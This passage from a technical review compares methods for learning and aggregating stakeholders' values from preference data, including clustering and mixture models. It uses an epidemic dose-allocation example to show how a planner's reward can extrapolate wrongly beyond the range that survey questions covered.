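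They then ranked replies by the low end of each distribution. For prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful replies, a model trained the standard way scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. In the better of the two versions, ranking by the low end reduced this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts fell from 68% to 66%. A planner could use the same rule to avoid plans that some stakeholders find terrible. But the lower the part of the distribution it uses, the closer a small group with extreme views comes to having a veto.

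### Shared values with personal weights

Other methods keep people's differences in the model. An early example, *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022), learns a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. Someone then compares the resulting behaviours, and the method uses their answers to set how much each reward counts.

Peschl and colleagues tested the method in simulated grid worlds. In one, an agent had to balance using a fire extinguisher against rescuing six lost people, and the simulated answers always ranked rescue first. The agent was saving everyone after about 10 questions but needed 25 to find a trade-off that closely matched the answers. To put the rewards on similar scales, the researchers divide each one by the total that its expert's own best behaviour earns. In the two-person example, this scaling would favour BBB. The method also leaves the moral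 problem to whoever answers the questions, because that person decides how much each expert counts.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build the reward from values instead of experts. They first learn one reward function for each value, which everyone shares, and then a set of weights for each person. If R₁ to Rₘ are the rewards for m values, person j's reward is

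Rⱼ(s, a) = wⱼ₁R₁(s, a) + … + wⱼₘRₘ(s, a).

In the epidemic, the values could be the prioritarian, distributive and restorative concerns. Stakeholders could then disagree about how much past service matters while agreeing on which plans reward it. This requires everyone to understand each value in much the same way, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think is reasonable in some fields, such as medicine. It may be less reasonable here because some people favour the elderly for their vulnerability and others for what they have given to society, so they may not agree on which value a plan that favours the elderly serves.

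The weights also depend on the units in which the modeller measures each value. In the paper's example, a driver cares twice as much about travel time as about fuel. A city route has costs of 1.8 for time and 2.0 for fuel, and a motorway has costs of 2.1 and 1.2. With weights of 2 for time and 1 for fuel, the total is 5.6 for the city route and 5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway. If the modeller used units of time a tenth as large, the time costs would be 18 and 21. The same weights would then give totals of 38 and 43.2, and the driver would take the city route. The modeller therefore has to fix the units before "twice as important" has a definite meaning.

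The researchers tested the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers in a network based on Shanghai's roads. For the firefighters, the learned rewards predicted more than 99% of comparisons correctly. For the drivers, routes that saved time also tended to save fuel, which made the weights harder to tell apart, as overlapping groups do in the epidemic. One driver's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The predicted routes were still almost as good by every measure.

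These tests used far more information than a survey could provide. The method learned what each value meant from 7,000 to 10,000 comparisons per value, each labeled with exactly how much better one option was. It learned the weights from the simulated people's complete decision rules rather than a sample of their choices.

### Clusters and mixtures

With only 20 answers per person, a planner may do better to estimate weights for groups of people who think alike. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this and tests it on real data about travel decisions, which were single choices rather than sequences.

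*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to sequences. The extended method assigns each person to the cluster whose weights best predict their answers, re-estimates the weights, and repeats. It also learns a policy for each cluster. The clusters should predict their members' preferences well and differ clearly from one another. These goals conflict because giving each person their own cluster would predict preferences best but might leave many clusters nearly identical.

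The researchers tested the clustering method on 15 simulated firefighters with five different sets of weights and on 28 simulated drivers with 14. It usually found four clusters of firefighters, whose weights predicted 97% of their members' preferences on average. For the drivers, it found four to six clusters, whose weights predicted 91%. Some people with different weights were therefore put in the same cluster. Some clusters with different weights also led to the same policy, so a planner could follow that policy without resolving the disagreement over weights.

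A separate policy for each cluster makes sense for a navigation app, which can give different drivers different routes, but in an epidemic everyone depends on the same doses. If 20 of 33 respondents put caregivers first and 13 put the elderly first, the planner must still decide whether to follow the majority, divide the phases between the two clusters, or look for a plan that both could accept. Clustering shows the disagreement, but adding up the clusters' scores raises the scale problem again.

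The model in *AllotNet* mixes eight sets of weights over seven ethical criteria. A component called a gate sets the mix according to what is known about each participant, so the model has no fixed clusters. The paper justifies this design by arguing that a single reward fitted to people from many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds. For example, if half the respondents always put A first and the other half always put B first, the pooled reward could be indifferent between the groups, although no respondent is.

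The paper's synthetic population gave 104 million responses, from which the model recovered the overall ranking of the criteria perfectly. It recovered the population's hidden segments less well, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Nobody has yet trained the model on real data, and the planned study would provide only several thousand comparisons for each part of its sample. A standard statistical model designed for small samples will be the baseline.

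The accompanying planner puts households in a queue for a person to review and cannot reject anyone. This keeps a human responsible for each decision, though a household far down the queue may still get nothing if the money runs out. The gate predicts how people from different backgrounds would judge a case, but someone must still choose whose predicted view the queue should follow.

Researchers have tested only two of these methods on answers from real people. They tested distributional preference learning on chatbot replies and the 2025 clustering method on travel choices. Neither test involved moral views about allocation over several rounds.

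### Planning beyond the survey

After settling on a reward, the planner still has to find the policy that maximises it. Survey respondents compared plans of only three phases, but a programme of twelve monthly phases has about 2.2 billion possible plans. The best of these may lead to states that no respondent considered, where the reward is an extrapolation.

Suppose the planner knows that a stakeholder has weights of 15 and 10 and a threshold of 0.8 for B. None of the questions involved a share above 0.4 for A, so every threshold for A from 0.4 to 1 fits the answers equally well. The planner now has six phases to allocate.

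| Plan | Score if A's threshold is 0.4 | Score if it is 0.6 | Score if it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABBBB | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| AAABBB | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| AAAAAB | 8 | 11 | 17 |

Each plan is the best six-phase plan under one of the three thresholds, although reordering its phases gives an equally good plan. If the planner initially treats all thresholds between 0.4 and 1 as equally likely, the estimate is 0.7 and the recommended plan is AAABBB. The third phase for A comes from this starting assumption, not from the stakeholder's answers. Holding back some answers to test the reward would not reveal the problem if the held-back questions also kept A at or below 0.4.

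In their study of firefighters and drivers, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that under certain conditions their method recovers the true reward, up to a constant, for the trajectories in the comparisons. They note that this guarantee does not cover other trajectories. If the true reward is a weighted sum of p features, precise comparisons between p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to determine it everywhere. A planner can therefore safely extrapolate a linear reward, but only if the stakeholder's view really is linear. If the view includes a threshold beyond the range of the questions, it is not linear, but the stakeholder's answers would be the same as if it were.

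In the clustering study by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, rewards that predicted preferences well still led to poor policies. They first learned rewards from a fixed set of comparisons, then computed the best policies for those rewards. In the firefighter simulation, the clusters' rewards predicted 91.5% of their members' preferences in held-out comparisons. Yet none of the resulting policies scored above zero on both professionalism and saving lives, while policies computed from the true rewards scored at least 4 on each.

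The full method also repeatedly asks the simulated people about trajectories that its current policies produce, updates the rewards and improves the policies. This brought the policies close to those computed from the true rewards. Some of the improvement may have come from having more answers, not just from asking about more relevant trajectories. The researchers say the method must work with fewer questions before people can use it in practice.

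A planner in the epidemic can apply the same idea with far fewer questions. The plan AAABBB depends on giving A a third phase, so after computing it, the planner can ask the stakeholder whether the next phase should go to A or B when A's share is 0.4. Someone with a threshold of 0.4 would choose B 88% of the time, while someone with a threshold of 0.6 or more would choose A 73% of the time. If there is no time to ask, AABBBB is the cautious choice because it scores 14 whatever the threshold is. However, it would leave 60% of A's members without the cure, even if the stakeholder thought they should all have it.

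Extrapolation can also hide disagreements between people. Suppose two stakeholders have the same weights and the same threshold for B, but one has a threshold of 0.4 for A and the other a threshold of 1. In a survey that never takes A beyond 0.4, they would tend to give the same answers, so a clustering method would have no basis for separating them. Both would support giving A the first two phases, and their disagreement would appear only when the third is allocated.
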